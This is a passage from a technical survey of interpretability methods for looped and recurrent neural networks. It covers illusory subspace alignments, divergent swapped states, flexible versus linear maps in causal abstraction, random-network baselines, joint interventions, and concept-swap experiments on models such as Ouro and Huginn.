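It might seem that a recurrent network would expose the illusion, because the altered state has to survive further iterations. A looped version of the toy shows that it need not. Let $y_t = 2h_2 + h_3$ be the readout after iteration $t$, let $f$ be one step of the algorithm, and let each iteration update the state by

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \big(f(y_t) - y_t\big)(1, 0, 1).$$

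The algorithm's step is $f(y) = y + 1$. Each iteration adds $(1, 0, 1)$ to the state, which raises the readout by 1, and so performs exactly one step, $y_{t+1} = f(y_t)$. Every ordinary state has the form $(y, 0, y)$. The table shows a swap from $x' = 3$ into $x = 1$.

| Swap | State after the swap | Readout | State one iteration later | Readout |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
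| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 3) | 3 | (2, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Illusory direction | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1, 2) | 4 |
| Whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |

After the illusory swap, the loop continues correctly from 3 to 4, then to 5 and so on, but its state stays wrong. The state always differs from the true source state by $(-1, 1, -2)$, which contributes $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$ to the readout. The update depends only on the readout, so both runs add the same vector at every iteration and the difference never changes. This holds for any $f$, so checking later iterations does not reveal the illusion.

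The conclusion that the iterations perform $f$ is correct, but the alignment wrongly places the variable in the first two coordinates. In a larger network, the conclusion about the step could also be wrong, for example if the swap activated a path that sent a finished answer straight to the output.

More varied inputs can sometimes reveal that an alignment is wrong. Suppose that on some inputs the first coordinate holds an unrelated number $z$, so that $h = (z, 0, x)$. Swapping the third coordinate still gives $x'$, but swapping the illusory direction gives $x + z' - z$, which leaves the output unchanged if $z$ is the same in both runs. Such inputs would be harder to construct for GPT-2, because the name's position itself produces the disconnected variation.

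### Swapped states that no input produces

No input takes the looped toy to $(2, 1, 1)$, because the second coordinate of a natural state is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps often produce states outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. Among convex sets of states, only boxes with sides parallel to the neuron axes avoid this for every swap of neurons. The paper also reports measurements of divergence from natural states in language models, for Boundless DAS and two other common methods.

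Divergence can be harmless. Let $\psi$ be all the computation after the swap, and $X$ a set of natural states. A difference $\delta$ lies in the behavioral null space if

$$\psi(h + \delta) = \psi(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } X.$$

Such a difference is harmless to claims about what $\psi$ does as a whole, but it can undermine claims about how $\psi$ works internally. In the looped toy, $(-1, 1, -2)$ is harmless to the claim that later iterations continue from 3, but not to the claim that the first two coordinates normally carry the value.

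Another harmless case arises when the network uses only the sign of a quantity. A counting network might mark its phase by a positive or negative number whose size varies with the count. Swapping the phase between runs with different counts would then pair a count with a phase value that never naturally occurs with it, but the network would still behave as it should if only the sign matters.

The paper calls divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. Its example is a small network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active, and otherwise to class B. One of the units computes

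$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is 0 on all four natural states. Two of these, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, belong to class A, and the other two, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, belong to class B. The experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to a class B state. Starting from $(0,0,1,0)$, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network answers A, as the experimenter hoped. But the normally inactive unit is now at 0.5 and the other two are at 0, so the answer comes entirely from a unit that no natural state activates.

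A hidden pathway can also cause errors later. In an extended version of the example, the same altered state gives class A when a separate context value is 0.5 but class C when it is 0.9. No natural state gives class C at either value. In a recurrent network, the rest of the state supplies a new context at every iteration, so a swap that looks correct after one iteration could plausibly fail several iterations later, or only on untested inputs.

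### Training swaps to stay near natural states

The paper's remedy is the extra term in DAS training mentioned earlier. For each swap, the experimenter finds natural states whose variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The extra loss, which the paper calls the counterfactual latent loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

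where $\hat h$ is the swapped state and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

The paper also tested a version that applies the loss only to the subspaces DAS identifies, using artificial states with two meaningful features. Training on this loss alone reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to classes outside their training set. These results are encouraging, but the setting is simple, and the paper notes that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

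In the looped toy, the remedy would select $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ rather than either of the disputed directions. Swapping from 1 to 3 along this direction reaches the target $(3, 0, 3)$ exactly, while the third-coordinate swap misses it by 2 and the illusory swap by about 2.45. Natural states vary only along $(1, 0, 1)$, so on these inputs a researcher does not need to decide which coordinate holds the value.

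### Checks for a learned subspace

The first check is null-space removal. For a direction inside an MLP, the researcher removes the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero, rescales the rest to length 1 and repeats the swap. If the effect is now much smaller, the original result may be a false positive, especially if swapping the whole MLP activation has no effect. For the state between iterations, the researcher would have to identify the heads that read the variable, then remove the directions those heads ignore. A looped transformer uses the same heads at every iteration, so the same set of directions might work for every iteration. As the toy example shows, passing this check doesn't rule out the illusion.

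Another useful check is to compare the effect of patching the learned subspace with that of patching the whole state at the same site. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. They trained single DAS directions with the usual cross-entropy loss in fourteen language models, at the last state before the output. The effect was significantly larger than that of the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. When they instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, the median deviation from it was 3%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

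Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping the DAS direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites inside the networks. In one movie-review example, swapping the whole state at a verb had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping the DAS direction had 86%. Keeping all later attention patterns as they were in the base run removed 89% of the DAS effect, so the learned direction had mainly changed where the model attended. At 4,300 sites, swapping the DAS direction moved the output toward the source's answer even though swapping the whole state had no significant effect in that direction. Most of these DAS effects were small.

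For this comparison, base and source should differ only in the variable under test. Otherwise, patching the whole state also changes other variables, and its effect is no longer a fair reference. The looped-transformer experiment of Massoli and colleagues passes this comparison, because swapping the entity directions never had more effect than swapping the whole vector. But the comparison can miss an illusion, because patching the illusory direction in the toy example has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

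The swapped state's distance from natural states is separate evidence, and a step hypothesis often implies which natural state to compare it with. In the six-node example, the swap after iteration 2 should put the base run at node 3 with two hops to go, just like an ordinary walk from node 4 on cycle $P$. The researcher can measure the distance between the swapped state and the state from that walk at the same iteration and positions, using distances between natural states with equal variable values as a baseline.

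If the swapped state is unusually far from natural states, the procedure in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* can help judge whether the difference matters. It isolates the part of the swapped state that nearby natural states with the intended values can't account for, adds that part to many other natural states, and checks whether the outputs change. In the toy example they would not change, and the procedure would classify the illusory swap as harmless, so the distance is worth reporting even when the outputs look right.

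The choice of site can prevent some of these problems. Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping in the residual stream, because no earlier component can send information around the swap at that position. When the swap is inside an MLP, the residual stream carries the base's value past it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and selects subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, instead of those with the largest effect. For a looped transformer, the natural site is the boundary between iterations.

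The boundary also provides a simple test of the experimental code. If the model doesn't receive the input again, copying the state at every position must reproduce the source's output exactly, as long as the two inputs have the same length and layout. If it does, the base's input still affects later iterations, so the experimenter has to measure the effect of the whole-state swap. A swap at the boundary still needs the distance check, because the illusory direction also works in the looped toy, where the three numbers are everything that one iteration passes to the next.

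## What a high interchange-intervention accuracy establishes

A swap can pass all of these checks without showing which algorithm the network runs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well one hypothesis, under one alignment, predicts the network's outputs after swaps. It does not measure how many other hypotheses would predict the same outputs, or how much of the success comes from fitting the alignment.

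### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS aligns variables with the hidden state through a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The result covers interchange interventions. The proof makes five assumptions:

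- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1.

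The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The network reaches only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every state its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, including the value of every variable. When a swap combines coordinates from two runs, the combination identifies both runs and therefore the counterfactual target. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused hidden state that makes the network output the target. Such a state always exists because uncountably many states lead to any given output.

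In the six-node swap with the source on cycle $Q$, the hypothesis of one hop per iteration predicts node 5. Suppose the network has already computed its whole answer by the time of the swap. A map of this kind could still turn the swapped coordinates into a state that leads the network to output node 5, and could produce the predicted output for every other pair too. IIA would then be 100%, even though the map would have computed the last two hops instead of the network.

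Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks, because an existence proof doesn't show that training can find them. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000.

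Flexible maps also removed differences in accuracy between layers that could indicate where a network keeps a variable. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations scored much lower at the third layer than at the first, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly at all three layers. But accuracy for the variable for the first object stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network's states seem to contain the object. So low accuracy with a flexible map is not clear evidence against an algorithm either.

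### What a linear map restores

To test whether rotations do better, we need networks whose algorithm we know. Interchange-intervention training, which Geiger and coauthors introduced in 2022, produces such networks by reversing DAS. The experimenter chooses which neurons should hold each variable, then trains the network's weights until swapping those neurons' activations between inputs gives the counterfactual targets.

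Sutter and colleagues used this method as a positive control. Their task compares three pairs of objects. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for "the objects in this pair are equal", the answer is

$$(A \land B) \lor (B \land C) = B \land (A \lor C).$$

The two sides of $(A \land B) \lor (B \land C) = B \land (A \lor C)$ suggest different algorithms. The left side suggests one that stores $A \land B$ and $B \land C$, and the right side one that stores $B$ and $A \lor C$. A separate network was trained to use each algorithm, with the variables in the second layer, and both algorithms were then tested on both networks. When the map between activations and variables was a rotation, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored almost 100% each time. The other algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With a flexible map, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

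This is good evidence that rotations can separate rival algorithms, but the training had placed each variable in its own neurons, which guarantees an encoding that a rotation can find. It doesn't show how well rotations work when the encoding isn't imposed by training. In the small GRUs that store tokens by magnitude, for example, every linear swap fails. Limiting the map to linear functions also doesn't always separate rival algorithms, since an invertible linear map fitted both rival counting programs to the GRU with a single token type.

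A linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but a flexible map may find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They offer no general rule for choosing between these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

Testing on new content helps to some extent. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When the names were new too, even flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, as they would if they had memorized particular names, but they still worked perfectly on the trained model. In the three-pair task, however, flexible maps fitted the wrong algorithm even though the test objects were new, since the objects in that task are random vectors.

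### Whether a loop limits this freedom

The theorem allows a different map in every layer. For a loop, we could require a single map that works at every iteration. Sutter and colleagues tested only networks without loops, so what follows is an argument and not an experimental result.

Requiring a single map for every iteration probably achieves little if the map is unrestricted. As long as the hidden state keeps changing, it identifies both the iteration and the input, so one map can treat the states from each iteration differently, as separate maps would. Swapping coordinates between iterations doesn't prevent this, because the combined coordinates still identify both sources.

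Requiring every iteration to use the same subspace is more useful with rotations. Choosing an eight-dimensional subspace of a 256-number vector means setting $8 \times (256 - 8) = 1{,}984$ free values. Separate subspaces for eight iterations have 15,872 free values, while a shared subspace has 1,984 and must fit the swaps from all eight iterations. Sharing therefore makes it harder to fit a wrong algorithm by adjusting the alignment.

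Fitting a map on early iterations and testing it on later ones further limits the freedom in choosing the map. A map that memorized the early states would be unlikely to work on the later ones, just as the maps for untrained models failed on new names. As with other swaps, the later iterations must come before the state settles.

Reading the output after every iteration could also help in models whose intermediate outputs are meaningful. In the six-node example, the swapped state would have to lead to node 1 and then to node 5. The theorem assumes only that some state leads to each final output, not that some state leads to each sequence of outputs. A flexible map could still give a misleadingly high accuracy by producing a state close to that of an ordinary walk through the same nodes. This would be harder if the experimenter let the map change only the answer positions, because the edges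 of the base graph would stay as they were.

### Several explanations in one small network

Ambiguity has sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched for explanations of small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this function from simpler ones, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

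They tested two such algorithms on all groups of neurons, without rotating the state. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, some for each algorithm. In a larger set of networks, the median number of perfect mappings grew from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

These numbers overstate the problem for step hypotheses in two ways. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may keep two copies of a variable. The task also has only four inputs apart from noise, so there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which is very little evidence for choosing between algorithms. A walk on a large graph allows far more varied swaps. Still, two different algorithms passed every test in the same network, so a perfect score cannot establish that an algorithm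 is the only one that fits.

In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less satisfying for someone asking whether the third iteration performs the third step, because two explanations with equal scores may imply different answers.

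Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A loop might have a similar effect because it uses the same weights for every hop, but this is speculative. Testing swaps for which the algorithms predict different outputs is a more dependable way to rule out explanations.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a baseline. The title refers to a 2009 study in which, according to a standard analysis of brain scans, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The equivalent in machine learning is an explanation that a method finds in a network with random weights.

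The basic test repeats the entire analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all $B$ random ones, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. The random networks need to be as wide as the trained one because a wider state gives DAS more directions to search. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS can score above chance on large untrained networks.

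According to the paper, many baselines take little compute, but DAS is a partial exception because the experimenter has to fit a new alignment to each random network. Repeating the full searches described earlier twenty times would take about 18 minutes on the binary-addition GRU and a week on Gemma-2-2B. Searching only the site that did best in the trained model would be faster but unfair, because the trained model would have had more chances to produce a high score than the random networks.

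Testing an untrained network as a control is much more informative when the experiment learns which subspace to swap than when it swaps whole vectors, as Sesodia and colleagues do. A learned subspace has fitted parameters that could make up for computation the network doesn't perform. Copying a whole vector involves no such parameters, so the control is easy to pass.

Higher accuracy than a random network shows that training put something relevant into the state. It doesn't show that the network runs the hypothesized algorithm, because a network that computes its whole answer in the first iteration would also score higher than a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends more specific baselines, including partly trained models and networks in which only one block has random weights. For a looped walker, a trained network with a different known schedule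 would be a better baseline than either. Interchange-intervention training could produce one network that makes one hop per iteration and another that makes every hop in the first iteration. A sound test should accept the one-hop hypothesis for the first network and reject it for the second.

### Changing two parts of the state at once

Most of the swaps described so far change one variable at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what such experiments can miss. Suppose that component $A$ feeds component $B$, and that one number describes the output of each, $a$ and $b$. If the experimenter replaces $A$'s output, $B$ recomputes its own, and with a linear connection this gives $b = ma + c$. If the experimenter replaces $B$'s output, $A$ keeps its original value $a_0$. The experiments therefore visit only two lines, and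 the term

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both. Two explanations that differ by a multiple of this term make identical predictions for every single replacement, but they can disagree when both outputs change.

Replacing one component at a time leaves more untested as the number of components grows. With two linearly connected components, the space of cubic polynomial explanations has 10 dimensions, and single replacements leave 3 of them untested. With five, they leave 40 of 56 untested.

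In real models the states only roughly follow such lines. Kadu and colleagues compared single and joint replacements in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single replacements would not have completely missed an interaction of this form in any run. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the term above was more than ten times larger under joint replacement, which would have made the interaction much easier to detect. They designed this analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks. The analysis also measures only how easy an interaction would be to detect, so it doesn't show whether the models have one.

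To measure an actual interaction, they used four outputs:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the replacements for $A$ and $B$, and 0 means that the component keeps its original output. If the two effects add up, $T$ is zero. For pairs of attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, the typical size of $T$ in the median run was 2.62% of the later head's usual effect. The largest value within a run had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both preregistered criteria for a small interaction. A comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise. Replacing one component at a time can miss interactions, but it would have missed little in this circuit.

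A step hypothesis needs a different joint test, because the algorithm's variables interact. For example, after two iterations, the base walk on cycle $P$ is at node 5 with two hops left. If we replace the node with 3, the output should be 5. If we replace the hop count with 1, the output should be 2. If we make both changes, taking each value from a different source run, the output should be 1. A network could pass both single tests and fail the joint one, for example if it uses the new hop count correctly only when the node comes from the base run.

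A similar test in MR-Loop would intervene before the sixth iteration, replacing the entity at [EQ] with the source's entity and marking $r_6$ as used. The model should then apply $r_7$ to the source's entity.

Joint swaps can also explain some failures. If two positions hold copies of the current node and either copy is enough, replacing one may change nothing, while replacing both redirects the walk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and suggests that it is common in neural networks. A failed swap at one position is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable.

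### Whether a higher score means a better explanation

Researchers also use scores to choose between explanations, but the better explanation does not always score higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies faithfulness, a score for circuits, which are selected parts of a network. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when the experimenter replaces the signals from everything outside it.

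One study used four automatic search methods to find circuits for four language-model tasks. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked which one gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on this check had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

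The problem also appeared in models with known mechanisms. In one of these, when the replacement signals were zeros, an edited circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons. Those higher-scoring edited circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the replaced signals put a circuit in unfamiliar conditions, and that its faithfulness score partly reflects how well it happens to tolerate those conditions. They took 100 cases where the wrong circuit had been chosen and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. This corrected the choice in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, which made success more likely. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough, so a small change in conditions can decide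 which circuit looks better.

These results concern faithfulness, and IIA may be less affected because an interchange intervention leaves most of the base run in place. But a swapped state can also differ from the states that later iterations normally receive, and DAS selects whichever subspace scores best under those conditions. The pair of looped networks with known schedules could also test this. The search should accept the right schedule and also score the subspace that holds the current node higher than subspaces that do not.

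### What to report with the score

An IIA score means little until we know what the network would have scored on the same pairs if the hypothesis were wrong. In the six-node example, a network that had already computed its answer could score 20% or 100%, depending on how the experimenter chose the cycles. A network that ignores the swap scores 16.7% if the cycles and starting nodes are independent, and 0% if the inputs share a cycle but start at different nodes. Reporting only a chance level of one in six would hide these differences, so a report should give the expected score under each rival hypothesis and the rule for choosing pairs.

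Each rival algorithm also needs its own alignment, trained for the same amount of time with the same subspace sizes and candidate sites. Otherwise the favored hypothesis may score higher because its alignment was searched for more thoroughly. The gap between the scores is more informative than either score alone, since a wrong algorithm scored about 75% in the positive control.

IIA should not normally exceed the network's accuracy without a swap. The fairest comparison is with accuracy on ordinary inputs that should put the network in the same situation as the swap, such as the walk from node 4 in the six-node example. If IIA is clearly higher than that, the alignment may be doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found IIA above the model's own accuracy even when the alignment was a rotation.

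A reported accuracy can easily include an interval for sampling error. If 946 of 1,000 independent swaps succeed, the 95% interval is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If 58 of 58 succeed, as in two of the tests on MR-Loop, success rates below about 95% are unlikely. These intervals cover only one network and one alignment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it also depends on a search with random elements. Repeating the search and training several networks shows how much the result varies, and it is better to report every run than only the best or the average. An average over Sesodia and colleagues' five looped transformers would have hidden the only one that composed the two walks.

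For a loop, the report should also give IIA separately for each iteration, next to the native accuracy for walks still unfinished at that point. It should say which iterations the researchers used to fit the alignment, how that alignment performed on the others, and whether a new alignment fitted to the later iterations did better. Kadu and colleagues recommend recording whether researchers fixed their hypotheses and criteria before or after seeing the data. A looped network has many positions, iterations and schedules to try, so readers also need to know how many the researchers tested before finding one that worked.

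## Tests on looped language models and continuous-thought models

Graph walks and permutations have a correct value for every step, but ordinary text does not. To test a language model, researchers have to write prompts whose answer plausibly depends on an intermediate concept with a name. One example is "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The prompt never mentions Italy, but the natural way to answer is to identify the country and then look up its currency. The high-level model has one intermediate variable:

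$$C = \mathrm{country}(x), \qquad Y = \mathrm{currency}(C).$$

Setting $C$ to Japan should change the answer to "yen". Setting it to France would be a poor test because France and Italy both use the euro.

This hypothesis is much weaker than the ones for graph walks. It has only two steps, so it predicts nothing about most of a model's iterations. The model may also skip identifying the country if its training text linked boots with lira.

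### Swapping a concept without a source run

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* applies the same eleven kinds of test to three models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, Huginn runs its four-layer core 16 times, and Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 separate layers.

The swap uses the matrices described earlier, which estimate how a small change in one state affects a later state. If $J$ is the matrix for a given layer and $u$ is the output head's vector for the word "Italy", the direction for Italy is

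$$d = \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|}.$$

On average, moving the state along $d$ raises the later score for "Italy" faster than moving it in any other direction. The experimenter shifts the state's component from the old concept's direction to the new concept's direction, at every token position and every layer in a chosen range. A trial succeeds if the model gives the answer that the new concept implies.

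This swap takes the new value from the output vocabulary, so it is not quite an interchange intervention, which would take the value from a run on another input. The swapped state may therefore differ from any state the model reaches when it identifies Japan itself. Doubling the strength of the swap cut the success rate from 38% to 7% in Ouro and from 13% to 1% in Huginn, so these swaps can easily push a state outside the range the model can use.

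The table gives the number of successes out of 48 for three categories of concept, and the success rate over all 192 trials. No trial in the fourth category, numbers, succeeded in either looped model. In Huginn, a window is the stretch of iterations just before a state for which the study had estimated directions.

| Where the swap applies | Countries | Months | Animals | All trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
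| Qwen, layers 24 to 48 | – | – | – | 42% |
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, last window only | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

Without a swap, Ouro answers 42 of the 64 prompts correctly and Huginn answers 28, so neither could have come close to 100%. In another test, the experimenter swapped a concept the model was about to name, and the new concept entered the model's top five predictions in 98% of cases for Huginn, 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. Huginn's low rates therefore don't mean that its directions are wrong. Huginn seems to have more trouble using a new concept than naming it. On a separate set of two-hop questions, swaps succeeded in 6% of trials for Huginn, 29% for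 Ouro and 52% for Qwen.

### Later iterations can undo a swap

A swap in only one of Ouro's iterations works less often than a swap in iterations 2 to 4. The swap in iteration 3 alone succeeded in 29% of trials, more often than the swap in iteration 2 alone. The pattern was the same in a version of Ouro trained further on reasoning, where the swap in iterations 2 to 4 succeeded in 35% of trials and the swap in iteration 2 alone in 17%.

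In the failed trials, after a swap in iteration 2 only, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among the model's predictions at the end of that iteration. By the end of iteration 4, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the old answer ranked first again, because the later iterations had recomputed the original concept. Ouro doesn't receive the input a second time, so the information they used must have come from parts of the state that the swap did not change, such as any that still represented the boot.

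Swaps in iteration 4 fail for a different reason, since no later iteration can undo their effect. The old answer already ranked first when iteration 4 began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

The repair also has limits. Deleting a single concept's direction in iteration 2 left all 42 of Ouro's correct answers intact, but deleting it in iterations 2 to 4 left only 30 correct. Deleting the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, in iteration 2 alone, left only 6 correct. Deleting ten directions for random words in iterations 2 to 4 left 37 correct.

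The average success rates also combine categories with very different results. For countries, swapping in iteration 2 alone worked 31 times out of 48, almost as often as the sustained swap. Nearly all the evidence for repair comes from months and animals. Successes fell from 16 with the sustained swap to 0 with the swap in iteration 2 alone for months, and from 24 to 9 for animals. The directions for different months are more similar to each other than those for different countries (average cosine similarity 0.67 versus 0.36), so swapping one month for another may change the state too little for the effect to last.

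In the fact-chain model of Massoli and colleagues, a single swap usually redirected the final answer, so looped models don't always repair a swap. A plausible reason is that a ten-hop chain takes nearly all of that model's six iterations, which leaves too few to start again from the beginning. Ouro can identify the boot-shaped country by its second iteration and still has two left.

### What repair does to a one-iteration test

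Suppose the hypothesis is that Ouro identifies the country in iteration 2 and uses it later. There are two versions of this hypothesis:

$$\text{carried:}\quad C_{t+1} = C_t, \qquad\qquad \text{re-derived:}\quad C_{t+1} = \mathrm{country}(x).$$

In the first version, each iteration passes the country on to the next, so swapping the country in iteration 2 alone should change the final answer to match the new country. In the second, each iteration identifies the country afresh from the prompt, so the same swap should leave the answer unchanged. The failed swap is therefore evidence against later iterations relying on iteration 2's result, but iteration 2 may still have identified the country.

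A sustained swap can't distinguish the two versions, because both predict the new answer when the experimenter supplies the country at every iteration. It does test whether the concept can control the answer at all. Ouro's 38% is evidence that it can, but we learn little from that result about how one iteration passes its result to the next.

Neither version explains all the results. Both predict that a swap in iteration 4 alone works as well as a sustained one, but it doesn't, because the state also carries an answer from earlier iterations. A better high-level model would need a variable for that stored answer. It might also need different rules for different prompts, since the country trials mostly fit the carried version and the month trials fit the re-derived one.

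Reading the output immediately after the swapped iteration avoids the repair. In the final output, a correct step followed by a repair looks the same as no step. Early reading is practical in Ouro because it was trained to make good predictions after every iteration. Mu and Wang relied on this when they used attention queries from a later iteration to correct Ouro's first-iteration answers.

### Re-injected input and settled states in Huginn

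Huginn receives the embedded prompt again at every iteration, which gives it another way to recover from a swap. On the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer Tokyo is readable from iteration 2 or 3 until the end. To test whether the state stores the answer, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* changed the re-injected input partway through the run.

The experiment used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. From a chosen iteration onward, it gave Huginn the other prompt's embedding but let its hidden state continue from the original run. The final output switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the change came after iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one took about four to rank first. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Huginn keeps recomputing the answer from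 the prompt. If so, swapping its hidden state at iteration 8 would probably not affect the final output, whatever iteration 8 had computed.

Decoding alone had already failed to find an ordered sequence of steps in Huginn. Lu and colleagues took 67 arithmetic questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn computed $2 \times 3$ before adding 1, the 6 should have become a likely prediction before the 7. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly as predictions in the first few iterations, with the final result ahead. On harder word problems, increasing the number of iterations from four to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% when Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

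Many looped language models settle, as some of the small models did. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared each state with the state after 128 iterations. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped one all quickly approached a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, $F(h^*) = h^*$. Ouro kept drifting. Even at a fixed point, the state still changes from layer to layer inside the block. Each layer has its own fixed point, so every iteration repeats the same cycle of states, with nearly the same attention patterns.

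Re-injecting the input contributes to this. In untrained 12-layer models, most designs settled with re-injection and none did without it. Blayney and colleagues partly explain this by splitting the update into

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the embedded input and $\mathcal{R}$ is the contribution of the attention and MLP layers. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude of 0.48. If $\mathcal{R}$ did nothing to maintain a swapped component, it would shrink to roughly 5% of its size in four iterations. A swap that lasts is therefore one that the layers actively preserve.

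They also found that each iteration resembles a complete pass through an ordinary transformer. Attention first spreads information between tokens, and later layers refine the prediction. This is consistent with Ouro working out the answer again in each iteration. But the measurements are coarse. They mainly cover how widely attention spreads and how well readouts perform, so two iterations could look alike and still do different things.

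### Disturbing the thoughts of larger models

Continuous-thought models usually run for a fixed number of iterations before they write an answer. Coconut, the best-known training method, gradually replaces written reasoning with "thoughts", which are last-layer vectors that the model feeds back in as inputs. A second method, CODI, trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to answer from thoughts, and makes the hidden states before the answer more similar between the two modes.

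Swapping a thought doesn't replace the model's whole state. The next thought is

$$z_{k+1} = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_k),$$

so the model can still attend to the question and to every earlier thought. If a swap has no effect, the model may have used one of these other routes.

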